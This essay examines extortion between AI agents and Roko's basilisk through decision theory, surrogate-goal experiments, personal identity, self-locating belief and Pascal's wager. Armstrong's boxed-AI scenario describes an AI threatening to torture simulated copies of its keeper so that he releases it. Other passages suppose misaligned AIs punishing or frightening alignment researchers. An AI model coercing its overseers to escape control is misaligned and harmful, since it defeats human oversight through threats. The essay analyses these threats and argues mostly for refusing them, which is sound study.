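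People seldom carry out threats that would also hurt themselves, but Kokotajlo argues that AIs might, because an AI could bind itself by altering its code, and other agents could verify the commitment more easily than they could read a human mind. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. The threat was harmless only because she couldn't make herself do it. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

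The problem with the argument for refusal is that a threatener can use the same reasoning. The victim resolves always to refuse because she assumes the threatener will adapt to her policy, but the threatener can resolve always to punish on the assumption that she will adapt to its policy. Either commitment would make sense if the other side adapted. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, argues that updateless reasoning doesn't remove this problem. It can help an agent avoid commitments that overlook obvious contingencies, but the agent still has an incentive to make its decisions depend less on the other side's. DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he sees no strong reason to think they will all bargain the same way.

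*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, argued instead that an agent can resist such influence by not simulating its opponent until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The revised, much weaker claim is that if two agents do race and their demands overlap slightly, the essay's method might prevent that overlap from leading to disaster.

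### Yudkowsky's reply from the ultimatum game

Yudkowsky thinks that sensible agents would not be drawn into such races. He uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. By backward induction she should accept even $1, so the proposer has no reason to offer her more. She could remove his incentive to be greedy by rejecting anything below $5, but then she would get nothing whenever he asked for $6.

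*Probabilistic Negotiation* explains Yudkowsky's alternative. If the proposer demands $6, she accepts with a probability just under 5/6. He then gets slightly less on average than the $5 he would get by proposing an equal split, and she still gets about $3.33. If he demands $9, she accepts with a probability just under 5/9, so he again averages slightly less than $5. She rejects greedier demands more often, but she never tries to destroy everything he might gain, because he may have made an honest mistake about what is fair.

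This would make Kokotajlo's war less likely. In the numerical example, the second AI thinks the first is entitled to 6⅔, and the first demands 8. If the second accepts with a probability just under 6⅔ ÷ 8, or 5/6, the two reach an agreement almost five times out of six.

The method also applies to pure extortion, where the threatener deserves nothing. With the payoffs used earlier, where the AI gains 5 from compliance and loses 1 by punishing, the victim can give in just under one time in six without making the threat worthwhile. If the AI loses only a thousandth as much by punishing her as it gains from compliance, she must give in less than one time in a thousand, which is almost the same as always refusing.

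The method requires her to know what the other side stands to gain, and it deters only if the other side considers her policy before making its demand. If a proposer has already committed to demanding $6 because he expected her to accept, both will lose by it. He could also use the method against her, penalizing her for having a different idea of fairness. An equal split of $10 is an obvious standard that both might accept. Two AIs with different values might find no such obvious standard for dividing a galaxy, and a one in six chance of war is much worse than the same chance of losing $10.

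### Making threats do less harm

Another approach is to change how agents bargain, so that the ability to hurt someone brings no advantage. Suppose a man and a woman have $10 to divide and agree to divide it so that each gains the same amount compared with what happens if their talks fail. If failure leaves both with nothing, they take $5 each. Now suppose he threatens to burn down her shed if the talks fail, which would cost him $1 and her $5. Compared with that outcome, they have $16 to gain between them, or $8 each, so he gets $7 and she gets $3. Under a threat-resistant bargaining value, they would instead measure their gains from what each would do in their own interest if the talks failed. He has no interest in burning the shed, so the threat doesn't count and they divide the money equally. But both have to adopt such a rule and agree on the baseline.

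Surrogate goals are meant to make threats harmless if they do happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, traces them in *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* to unpublished work from 2016 by Caspar Oesterheld, who worked there at the time. Tobias Baumann named the idea in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business owner who lets an AI make decisions for him. A competitor might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves the local market. So the owner instructs his AI to care as much about preventing the competitor from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The competitor can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost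 and with the same chance of success. If the AI refuses to give in and the competitor burns the money, the owner loses nothing.

Unlike a commitment never to give in, a surrogate goal leaves the competitor no worse off, so the competitor has no reason to resist it. The owner also doesn't have to work out which side would give in first. But the competitor has to believe that the AI really cares about the burning money. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a competitor that thinks the surrogate goal is a trick will threaten the original one, which leaves the owner no worse off than doing nothing.

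Oesterheld and colleagues tried this with language models in 101 scenarios. Each paired an ordinary threat with a threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same amount, and they tested whether a model gave in equally often to both. Instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, and so did a procedure that used three separate prompts. The first asked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, the second translated any such threat into the ordinary kind, and the third asked for a response to the translation. The third prompt therefore didn't reveal that the original threat was harmless. This procedure also had the fewest side effects, such as making a model give more weight to wasted money when nobody was threatening to burn it. The experiments show that current models can carry out the instruction, but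 not that a hostile AI would believe they were doing so.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate when their original strategies would lead to conflict. Under certain assumptions about their beliefs, each player prefers to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had given way completely. In Chicken, for example, neither player would do worse than if it had swerved.

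It can be hard to tell whether a safe improvement exists. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives efficient methods for some cases but proves that others are NP-hard, which means no known method solves them all quickly. AIs might also make commitments that rule out such improvements before anyone has considered them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes a workshop on how AI companies could avoid this, which led to a new research agenda in April.

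This work may matter most to people as a way to keep them from being used as hostages. An AI that cares about human beings could adopt a surrogate goal, so that a hostile AI trying to influence it would threaten something worthless instead of people. But nobody could personally use the method against Roko's AI, because people can't make themselves dread the burning of money as much as they dread torture.

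### Norms among many agents

Critch thinks it is a mistake to focus on a single agent that might treat us badly, as stories about the basilisk do. If agents can influence one another through reasoning alone, there may be a great many of them, including distant civilizations. Each would then do better to work out what they could all accept than to bargain with the others one by one. He expects their norms to include respect for boundaries, such as those of a body, a home or a civilization, which others should cross only with consent. Torturing people to control what they do would violate such a norm.

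A result called Payor's lemma suggests how agents could settle on a norm without reasoning about one another forever. Let *x* be the statement that they uphold the norm, and write □*x*, as before, for the statement that *x* has a proof. Suppose the axioms prove that □(□*x* implies *x*) implies *x*. Then they prove *x*, as follows:

1. By ordinary logic, *x* implies (□*x* implies *x*).
2. Therefore □*x* implies □(□*x* implies *x*).
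3. By assumption, □(□*x* implies *x*) implies *x*.
4. From steps 2 and 3, □*x* implies *x*.
5. Step 4 now has a proof, so □(□*x* implies *x*).
6. From steps 3 and 5, *x*.

However, the lemma does not determine the content of the norm, and the proof would be equally valid if *x* were the statement that the agents all practise extortion. The case against extortion therefore depends on Critch's view that respect for boundaries would appeal to many kinds of agent, and he leaves most of the argument for that view to later work.

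Readers of his essay raised several objections. Many civilizations may have lost control to misaligned AIs, so the society he describes might consist mostly of those AIs. An agent with little to fear from others has less reason to respect their boundaries. Humans might not count as members of this society, or might already count as violators of its norms because of how they treat animals. Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms, and he doesn't present them as a solution to AI safety. At most, they give some reason to doubt that extortion would be normal among agents that can reason about one another.

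### Refusing a future AI

No theorem yet shows that an agent following any of these decision theories is immune to extortion. For FDT, an unconditional theorem is impossible, because an FDT agent would pay the mechanical blackmailer if she makes too many mistakes. A more limited theorem would need a definition of a threat, an assumption about which threateners the agent is likely to meet, and a precise account of logical dependence, which these theories still lack. The 2025 and 2026 work on safe Pareto improvements mostly addresses the separate problem of limiting the damage when bargaining fails.

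A person refusing Roko's AI is in a better position than the theory alone would suggest. The AI decides whether to punish her after she has already declined to help, whereas a blackmailer decides whether to send a threat in the first place. If the AI can tell that she would have refused whatever it did, its best policy is to leave her alone. To punish a reconstruction of her, it would need to know her mind in detail, so it would presumably learn that she would have refused. An AI that encountered her while she was still alive could hurt her with much less knowledge, and might mistake her for someone the threat could have swayed.

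The AI might try to stop refusal from protecting people by committing itself to punish everyone who didn't help, including those who would never have given in. That would start a commitment race, but a person who refuses has an advantage. The AI can find out what she did, but she can't find out what it has committed itself to, so its commitment can't influence her decision.

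## Threats against copies and simulations of a person

Someone who refuses Roko's AI in 2010 may be dead long before it exists, so the argument usually has the AI rebuild her mind in a computer and torture the copy. The copy could matter to her because it would be her, and she would still have the torture ahead of her. It could also matter because she might already be the copy, reliving 2010 inside a machine. These worries are independent, so even someone who is sure that no copy could be the original can wonder whether she is a copy with a false belief about her past.

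### Would the copy be her?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a machine on Earth that destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. A machine on Mars then builds a replica out of new matter, and the replica wakes with all his memories. In a variant, the scanner leaves him alive, and he can talk to his replica while knowing his own heart will fail within days. The AI's copy of a dead donor resembles the first replica, although the AI would make it decades after the donor's death.

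According to psychological-continuity views, a person survives as whoever inherits her memories, intentions and character in the right way. If any reliable process counts as the right way, an accurate copy of her is her, and she can fear its torture as she would fear a painful operation next year. If the same brain has to carry the memories, the copy is someone else. The copy is also someone else according to animalism and brute-physical views, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls them, because they tie survival to the body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* also lists a "simple view", on which identity doesn't consist in physical or psychological facts, so even a perfect copy might or might not be her.

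Parfit's case of fission is a problem for psychological theories of personal identity. Surgeons put each half of a person's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with that person's memories and character. The original person can't be identical to both, since they are not identical to each other, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. Many defenders of these theories therefore add that a person survives as someone later only if nobody else has an equal claim to be her. On this view, an AI that made a thousand copies of someone and tortured them would be torturing a thousand other people.

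In *Is personal identity what matters?*, Parfit (2007) argues that psychological continuity and connectedness still matter when identity fails or is indeterminate. On his view, a person has about as much reason to fear for an accurate copy as for her own future self, so doubt about whether the copy is her should not reassure her. But connectedness comes in degrees, so she has less reason to fear for a poor copy.

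If the copy is someone else, she may still be horrified by its suffering. But then the AI doesn't need a copy of her, because it could threaten to hurt any stranger instead.

### Rebuilding a person from records

Parfit's scanner copies a living body, but an AI trying to rebuild a donor cremated in 2040 would have only her emails, photographs, perhaps her genome, and whatever other people remembered about her. A human brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so even at one bit each, describing hers would take a hundred trillion bits. If she left a million words of writing, at about ten bits a word, they would provide ten million bits, a ten-millionth of that amount.

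This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because people's brains have much in common and the AI could fill in that part. It couldn't fill in details that were particular to her and left no trace, such as what she thought when she read Roko's post. Making every possible version wouldn't help much. If only a hundred independent yes-or-no details were missing, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰, and the AI couldn't tell which was right. People who are still alive when the AI arrives, or whose brains have been preserved in enough detail, are more exposed.

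Poor records do less to weaken the worry that she is already a copy, because a copy can believe it is the original without closely resembling anyone, as long as its past seems real to it.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) examines this worry through a story. Dr. Evil is on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth, when he gets a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone. The Force writes that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of his base. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the same letter. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

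Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but Elga thinks he should surrender because he can't rule out that he is Dup, his duplicate. His memories of growing up as an evil mastermind don't rule it out, because Dup has the same memories. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who spends a night in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake at one and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at one, remembering no earlier awakening gives him no reason to think it is one o'clock.

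Elga's principle, Indifference, is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence", where credence means degree of belief. A centered world is a possible world together with a particular person and time in it. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centers couldn't tell their situations apart.

If there are *N* indistinguishable copies besides the original, this gives *N* + 1 equally likely possibilities, so each person's credence in being a copy should be *N*/(*N* + 1). That is 1/2 for Dr. Evil and 99 per cent for someone with 99 copies.

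Elga is uneasy about the result because Dr. Evil could protect himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats that would suffer if they surrendered. The Force could then respond with thousands of its own.

### Armstrong's boxed AI

Stuart Armstrong's story of February 2010 replaces the Force with an AI confined to a box, able only to exchange text with its keeper, Dave. The AI threatens to create several million conscious copies of Dave and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out. Each copy will start in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and relive everything since, and the torture will begin only if the copy also refuses. The AI then asks how sure Dave is that he is outside the box. If he believes there are three million copies, then under Elga's principle he should put the chance that he is outside at about one in three million.

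This threat can move even a follower of causal decision theory (CDT). If Dave is a copy, his refusal will cause his own torture in the ordinary sense, because the AI is watching what he decides. Let *h* be the harm of the torture and *D* the harm, by his own lights, of releasing the real AI. Refusing has an expected cost of *hN*/(*N* + 1), and releasing has an expected cost of *D*/(*N* + 1). Under CDT, he should therefore release the AI if

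*N* × *h* > *D*.

For Dr. Evil, *N* is 1, so he should surrender if torture would be worse for him than giving up his plans. For Dave, *D* may be the end of humanity, but the AI can always name a larger *N*. The argument works even if Dave doesn't care about his copies or believe that his decision affects anyone's prediction. The real Dave reasons the same way and opens the box, even though the AI can't harm him.

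Under functional decision theory (FDT), Dave can refuse for the reason given in the previous section, since an AI that knows him well enough to copy him can foresee his refusal. Several of Armstrong's readers gave a version of this answer.

Others asked how the AI could have learned enough about Dave through a text terminal to copy him. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers two further objections to setups where agents can't tell whether they are in a simulation. One is that nobody can simulate consciousness, in which case Dave can infer that he is real because he is conscious. The other is that a capable agent could run an experiment that exposes the simulation. Such an experiment seems unlikely to help Dave, since an AI that controlled everything he saw could fake the result.

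### Must the credences be equal?

Elga tries to derive Indifference from a case in which researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads. They wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga thinks whoever wakes has learned nothing about the toss and so should still have a credence of 10 per cent in heads.

Let *a* be the credence Al should have in being Al if both of them woke up. The coin has no bearing on that, so "heads, and I am Al" has probability 0.1*a*, and "tails, and I am the duplicate" has probability 0.9(1 − *a*). When only one of them wakes, he knows that one of these is true. His credence in heads stays at 10 per cent only if

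0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1,

and the solution is *a* = 1/2.

In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that this argument is circular. If *a* were 0.9, the man who wakes would think he was probably Al, and since Al wakes only after heads, he should raise his credence in heads to 50 per cent. He has reason to stay at 10 per cent only if he already thought he was equally likely to be Al or the duplicate. Elga replied to them that one could accept the 10 per cent figure as an independently appealing premise. They don't find it appealing, but they consider equal credence a reasonable default and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender.

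Weatherson (2005) argues in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each of 37 slots the same probability, whereas Dr. Evil doesn't know who he is. He could treat the two possibilities alike by giving each a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8, instead of exactly one half. Weatherson also points out that with infinitely many numbered copies, Indifference gives each number a probability of zero, although one of them must be right.

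Neither point entitles Dave to be confident that he is outside the box, but a theory of evidence that Weatherson mentions might. On this theory, when a person sees her hands, her evidence includes the fact that she has hands, which rules out her being a brain in a vat. But a simulated Dave who accepted the theory would mistakenly feel just as confident that he was outside the box.

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that rationality doesn't require any particular credence here. When someone wakes without a clock, a biological process has determined when she woke, and her credences about the time can reflect what she knows about that process. But no process places a person in Dr. Evil rather than in Dup. Adlam argues that in practice such credences only express how much someone cares about each copy. In one of her examples, five copies of a person, numbered 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10,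 sleep for a year and receive food in proportion to their numbers. On waking, each bets on what her number is. They should all bet on 1 if they want the largest total winnings, but on 10 if they care about each copy in proportion to her mass.

Adlam therefore thinks a simulation argument can establish at most that people who care equally about all their copies should think they are probably simulated. A donor who cares only about her flesh-and-blood self could rationally ignore the threat, though she would still suffer if she were a copy.

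In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes defends a version of Indifference. One of his arguments is that Dr. Evil can't favour the view that he is the original without realizing that Dup, who has the same evidence, favours the same view about himself. Adlam replies that if no credence is required, this disagreement doesn't show that either of them has made a mistake.

A possible compromise is to give less credence to being massively deceived, as a copy living in a fake 2010 would be. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines this idea. If being a deceived copy gets a tenth of the weight of being the original, a person with one copy has a credence of 1/11 that they are the copy. But a million copies would together still have 100,000 times the original's weight, so a fixed discount protects people only from threats that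 involve few copies.

The bias also leads to strange probabilities for a fair coin. Suppose an undeceived person lives on Monday, and a fair coin then decides whether the only person alive on Tuesday is deceived (heads) or undeceived (tails). On Monday, heads and tails should be equally likely. But with the same discount, the total weight is 1.1 for heads and 2 for tails, so before taking any evidence into account, one should give heads only about a 35 per cent chance.

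### Copies that nobody has made

Dave can use indifference to divide his credence if the copies exist, but not to work out how likely they are to exist. Elga calls it absurd to give equal credence to being oneself and being a brain in a vat in some other possible world. Only copies that somebody actually makes count, but they can be made later, because centered worlds can differ in time, as O'Leary's two awakenings do.

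Let *s* be the probability that the AI makes the *N* copies. If Dave's own situation gives him no evidence about whether it does, his credence in being a copy is *sN*/(*N* + 1), which is always less than *s*. If he instead weights each possible world by the number of people in it who are in his situation, his credence is *sN*/(*sN* + 1). If *s* is one in a thousand and *N* is one million, the first credence is about 0.1 per cent and the second is about 99.9 per cent.

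The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the second time she doesn't remember the first. Elga argued in 2000 that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. Adlam favours a view on which the probability stays at one half. If Dave extends Elga's answer by counting copies, the AI can make him almost certain that he is a copy by naming a large enough number of copies, unless *s* shrinks as fast as that number grows.

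*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a post by a newcomer to these questions, uses a similar calculation to revive the basilisk without acausal blackmail. Suppose one person in ten thousand wonders whether to help create such simulations in an ordinary universe, while nearly every observer does in a simulation-filled one. Anyone who wonders about it then has evidence of 10,000 to 1 in favour of the simulation-filled universe. But if she had given that hypothesis a probability of one in a billion, the evidence would raise it only to one in 100,000. The same method would give someone thinking about soup evidence for a universe full of simulated soup-lovers, and the post concedes that the calculation would apply to any hypothesis on which most observers share one's thoughts. Its author later came to doubt the method altogether, because exactly one observer is her on either hypothesis.

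Armstrong's threat has a further problem if the AI will make the copies only after the real Dave refuses. If Dave is about to give in, the real Dave, who thinks exactly as he does, will give in too. There will then be no copies, so he must be the real Dave and has nothing to fear from refusing. If he is about to refuse, there will be copies and he is probably one of them, so he should give in. CDT therefore gives him no stable answer. The AI can avoid this problem by running the copies whatever he decides, but it has to do so before he can switch it off.

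### Why run the simulations?

The probability *s* depends on whether the AI has a reason to make the copies. The boxed AI has one, because it wants Dave to open the box and he still can. But it could also be bluffing. Armstrong and Elga rule this out by assuming that their characters know the threatener is honest.

Roko's AI has less reason to run such simulations. If it simulates a donor in 2010 and she pledges everything she owns, no real project receives anything and the AI arrives no sooner. It would have a motive only if it were following a policy meant to influence the real people of 2010. That requires the updateless reasoning described earlier, and those people would have to be able to tell whether the AI would follow through. Someone who thinks she might be a copy can have reason to comply under an ordinary decision theory, but the AI still needs an unusual one to have reason to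 carry out the threat.

The same is true of a misaligned AI that simulates an alignment researcher and frightens her into quitting.

An AI might simulate 2010 for other reasons, such as studying history or testing predictions about human behaviour. If such simulations were common, people might reasonably suspect they were in one. But they would have no reason to expect torture for keeping their money or working on alignment, because an AI that only wanted to study or predict what people did would have no reason to punish them for it.

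## Opposing threats and very small probabilities

None of the objections so far reduces the probability of punishment to zero. Someone could accept all of them, put the remaining chance at one in a billion, and still worry, because there is no limit to how long or severe the imagined torture can be, and a billionth of a large enough harm is still a large harm. Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning since the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal used it to recommend belief in God.

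### Pascal's wager and its rivals

Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, but everyone has to bet one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out his main argument in a table, where *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are finite numbers.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

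If God exists with probability *p*, wagering for God is worth *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁, where *f*₁ is the finite payoff if God doesn't exist. This is infinite for any nonzero *p*, however small. Wagering against God has only a finite value, so anyone who maximizes expected utility should wager for God.

The best-known objection is that the table leaves out other gods. Denis Diderot wrote in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. J. L. Mackie added that the people who are saved might be the Anabaptists, the Mormons, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. James Cargile showed how easy it is to add more gods, since for every real number *x* there might be a god who likes contemplating *x* more than anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

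Infinite rewards cause another problem. A person who resolves to wager for God only if her lottery ticket wins also has infinite expected utility, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite. Roko's lottery trick resembles this strategy, although he relied on the branches of a quantum universe rather than infinite utility. With a finite punishment and only one world, a ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning would remove only a ten-millionth of the danger.

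### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a version without infinities. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the victim refuses. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the chance that he isn't would have to be unimaginably small to offset so many deaths. Yudkowsky was considering a mind that assigns higher probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Since 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, a threat's harm can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he couldn't say what was wrong with the calculation, and he worried that an AI would follow it.

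*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any such promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶), so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one. He can find no mistake in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

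Pascal had a better defence earlier in the conversation. When the mugger raised his promised repayment from ten times the wallet's contents to 2,000 times, Pascal replied that the larger payment was also much less likely. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Pascal lost the wallet because he then settled on one probability for every promise, however extravagant, and let the mugger choose the amount afterwards. A reader of Roko's post does the same if she decides there is a one in a billion chance of punishment and only then imagines how bad it could be.

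*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a policy of ignoring threats and accepting only mutually beneficial trades works against Yudkowsky's mugger, who makes a threat, but not against Bostrom's, who proposes a trade. Roko's AI also makes a threat, so the case for refusal applies to it, with the limits already described.

Many researchers expect superintelligent AI to exist one day, so someone who fears the basilisk may consider it much less far-fetched than a wizard from another dimension. But a high probability that superintelligence will exist doesn't imply a high probability that it will torture people over donations they made or withheld decades earlier. Similarly, Pascal never doubts that the mugger exists, only that he can do magic and will keep his word. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) shows that a mugging can also use realistic premises. His mugger,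 who wants a pint of beer, appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the tiny but real chance that an everyday act will affect it.

### Three AIs with different demands

The many-gods objection also applies to future AIs. Roko's AI punishes people who did not help, but a misaligned AI could punish people who worked on alignment, and a third could punish people who yield to threats. An AI that opposed extortion, or competed with AIs that practised it, might want people to expect punishment for giving in. The problems of motive and foresight described earlier apply to such an AI as they do to Roko's.

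The table shows what each of the three would do to a researcher, assuming that if she works on alignment, she also donates enough to satisfy Roko's AI.

| What she does | Roko's AI | AI that punishes alignment work | AI that punishes yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on alignment because she fears Roko's AI | Spares her | Punishes her | Punishes her |
| Works on alignment for other reasons | Spares her | Punishes her | Spares her |
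| Avoids alignment because she fears a misaligned AI | Punishes her | Spares her | Punishes her |
| Avoids alignment for other reasons | Punishes her | Spares her | Spares her |

She can't satisfy all three. If these were the only possibilities, she would do better not to act out of fear, since that would expose her to punishment by one more AI whichever career she chose. But we can just as easily imagine a fourth AI that spares only people who act out of fear.

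### When the probabilities do not cancel

Yudkowsky described a reply to this objection in 2007. Infinite rewards from rival gods are easy to treat as equal, but finite harms cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. If the probabilities differ even slightly, that difference multiplied by an enormous harm can outweigh everything else.

Suppose there is a 2 in a billion chance that Roko's AI will punish a person if she doesn't comply, and a 1 in a billion chance that an opposing AI will punish her if she does. Either punishment would do 10¹² units of harm. Her expected loss is 2,000 units if she refuses and 1,000 if she complies, so complying reduces it by 1,000 units. If a unit is as bad as one miserable day, that is nearly three years of misery, which might be reason enough to give away a lot of money.

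Let *p*₁ be the chance of punishment for refusing, *p*₂ the chance of punishment for complying, *h* the harm and *d* the cost of complying. Complying is better if

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *d*/*h*.

The larger the harm, the smaller the difference in probability has to be. If *h* is 10¹² and *d* is 100, a difference of one in 10 billion is enough.

In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan derives the same kind of inequality for Pascal's argument. He first explains why rival gods don't defeat the argument just by having some chance of existing. Suppose someone draws one marble from an urn of a million, only one of which is white. One lottery ticket wins if the marble isn't white, and another wins if it is. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have the same expected utility, yet anyone would choose the first. Duncan avoids this absurd result by using an arbitrarily large finite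 number for the value of salvation. The right-hand side of the inequality is then practically zero, and all that matters is which god is more likely.

The same is true of an AI that could inflict an arbitrarily large harm. If the chances in the example were 1 and 2 in a billion rather than 2 and 1, complying would lose 1,000 units instead of gaining them. To decide whether to comply, the person would have to estimate, to within about a billionth, the probabilities of two kinds of AI that nobody has ever seen. A commenter on *Could Roko's basilisk acausally bargain with a paperclip maximizer?* objects that all arguments resembling Pascal's wager depend heavily on the relative sizes of tiny probabilities backed by very little evidence.

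### Does anyone know which threat is more likely?

Philosophers call it cluelessness when someone can't tell which of her options has the better consequences overall. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which can change when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child they have. What that child does will probably matter far more than the help did.

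Greaves argues that such effects do not cancel out in reality. If there are *n* independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the size of their total tends to grow in proportion to the square root of *n*. But the helper has no more reason to think that a particular good effect will follow from helping than from walking on. If she treats the two possibilities as equally likely, the unforeseeable effects contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, and she can decide based on the effects she foresees.

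One of the first commenters on Yudkowsky's post applied this reasoning to the mugging. Typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause enormous suffering if the people running our simulation had programmed it strangely, but not typing it might too, and nobody worries about typing it. Another commenter answered that the mugger has at least said what he will do, and that people tell the truth more often than they would by chance. Roko's argument lacks even this slight evidence, since no AI has said what it will do.

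A well-known problem with treating possibilities as equally likely is that the result depends on how one divides them up. A book taken from a shelf is either red or not red, which suggests a probability of one half that it is red, but a list of ten colours suggests one tenth. The same problem arises with AIs. If someone divides them into those that want her to comply with Roko and those that don't, the threats cancel. If she instead gives equal weight to the three AIs in the table, two of them would punish her for complying out of fear.

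Greaves therefore distinguishes simple cases, in which we have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, from complex ones, in which treating the possibilities as equally likely doesn't help. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that this distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. In any case, the threats from future AIs are not perfectly symmetrical. People who still fear the basilisk have given reasons to think the difference favours complying, which deserve an answer.

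A popular argument is that Roko's version is more likely because it is famous. Far more people have heard of the basilisk than of an AI that punishes cowardice, so more people could respond to it. This might make the basilisk a focal point (or Schelling point), an outcome that people and AIs converge on without communicating because it stands out.

But the basilisk's fame helps a bluffing AI as much as one that would carry out its threat, and people can learn little from it about what the AI wants, since most retellings have changed Roko's demand. The fame also helps an AI that punishes people for yielding, because without a famous threat it would have hardly anyone to punish.

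Defenders of Pascal have made a similar appeal to tradition, arguing that Cargile's number-loving gods can be dismissed because no religion worships them. Duncan accepts that scripture may make a god who saves only Christians slightly more likely than one who saves only non-believers. But he thinks a just god would be more likely to reward people for following the evidence than to condemn them for it, which favours the second god. He concludes that nobody can weigh these considerations precisely enough to say which god is more likely, when the difference might be a thousandth of a percentage point. The appeal to tradition is weaker still for the basilisk. Scripture is at least presented as a record of what God has said and done, whereas Roko would have written the same post whether or not such an AI was ever going to exist.

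A better reason is that nearly any AI would want to have been created, because it couldn't pursue its goals otherwise. AIs that punish people for not helping therefore seem more likely than AIs that punish people for helping. This breaks the symmetry, but people still can't use it to decide what to do, because many different AIs could be built, and making one more likely makes others less likely. Each would want people to have helped it rather than its rivals. A paperclip maker would want to exist as much as Roko's AI would, and it would want alignment research to have failed.

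Simplicity might also favour the familiar threat. William Lycan and George Schlesinger defended Pascal's God by arguing that a perfect being is a simpler hypothesis than its rivals. Similarly, an AI that punishes people for giving in to another AI is more complicated than that other AI, which is some reason to think it less likely. However, an AI that punishes alignment work is no more complicated than one that rewards it.

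These arguments don't give a single probability. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) represents this kind of uncertainty with a set of probabilities instead. One option is better than another only if it has at least as high an expected value under every probability in the set and a higher one under at least one. In the paper's example, a donor chooses between two charities. One saves a child from malaria, worth 10 units, and the other grants a sick child's wish, worth 1. The future is worth 50 units, or −100 if resources run out. The chance of resources running out is 0.3 if the donor funds the wish, but could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor funds the malaria charity. Granting the wish then has an expected value of 6, while saving the child has one between −60 and 15. Neither donation is better, so both are permissible.

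A person threatened by opposing AIs is in a similar position. Suppose each of the two chances of punishment could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 in a billion, independently of the other. With a harm of 10¹² units, the benefit of complying is between −1,500 and 1,500 units, before subtracting perhaps 100 units for the burden of complying. On this approach, complying is rationally permissible but not required.

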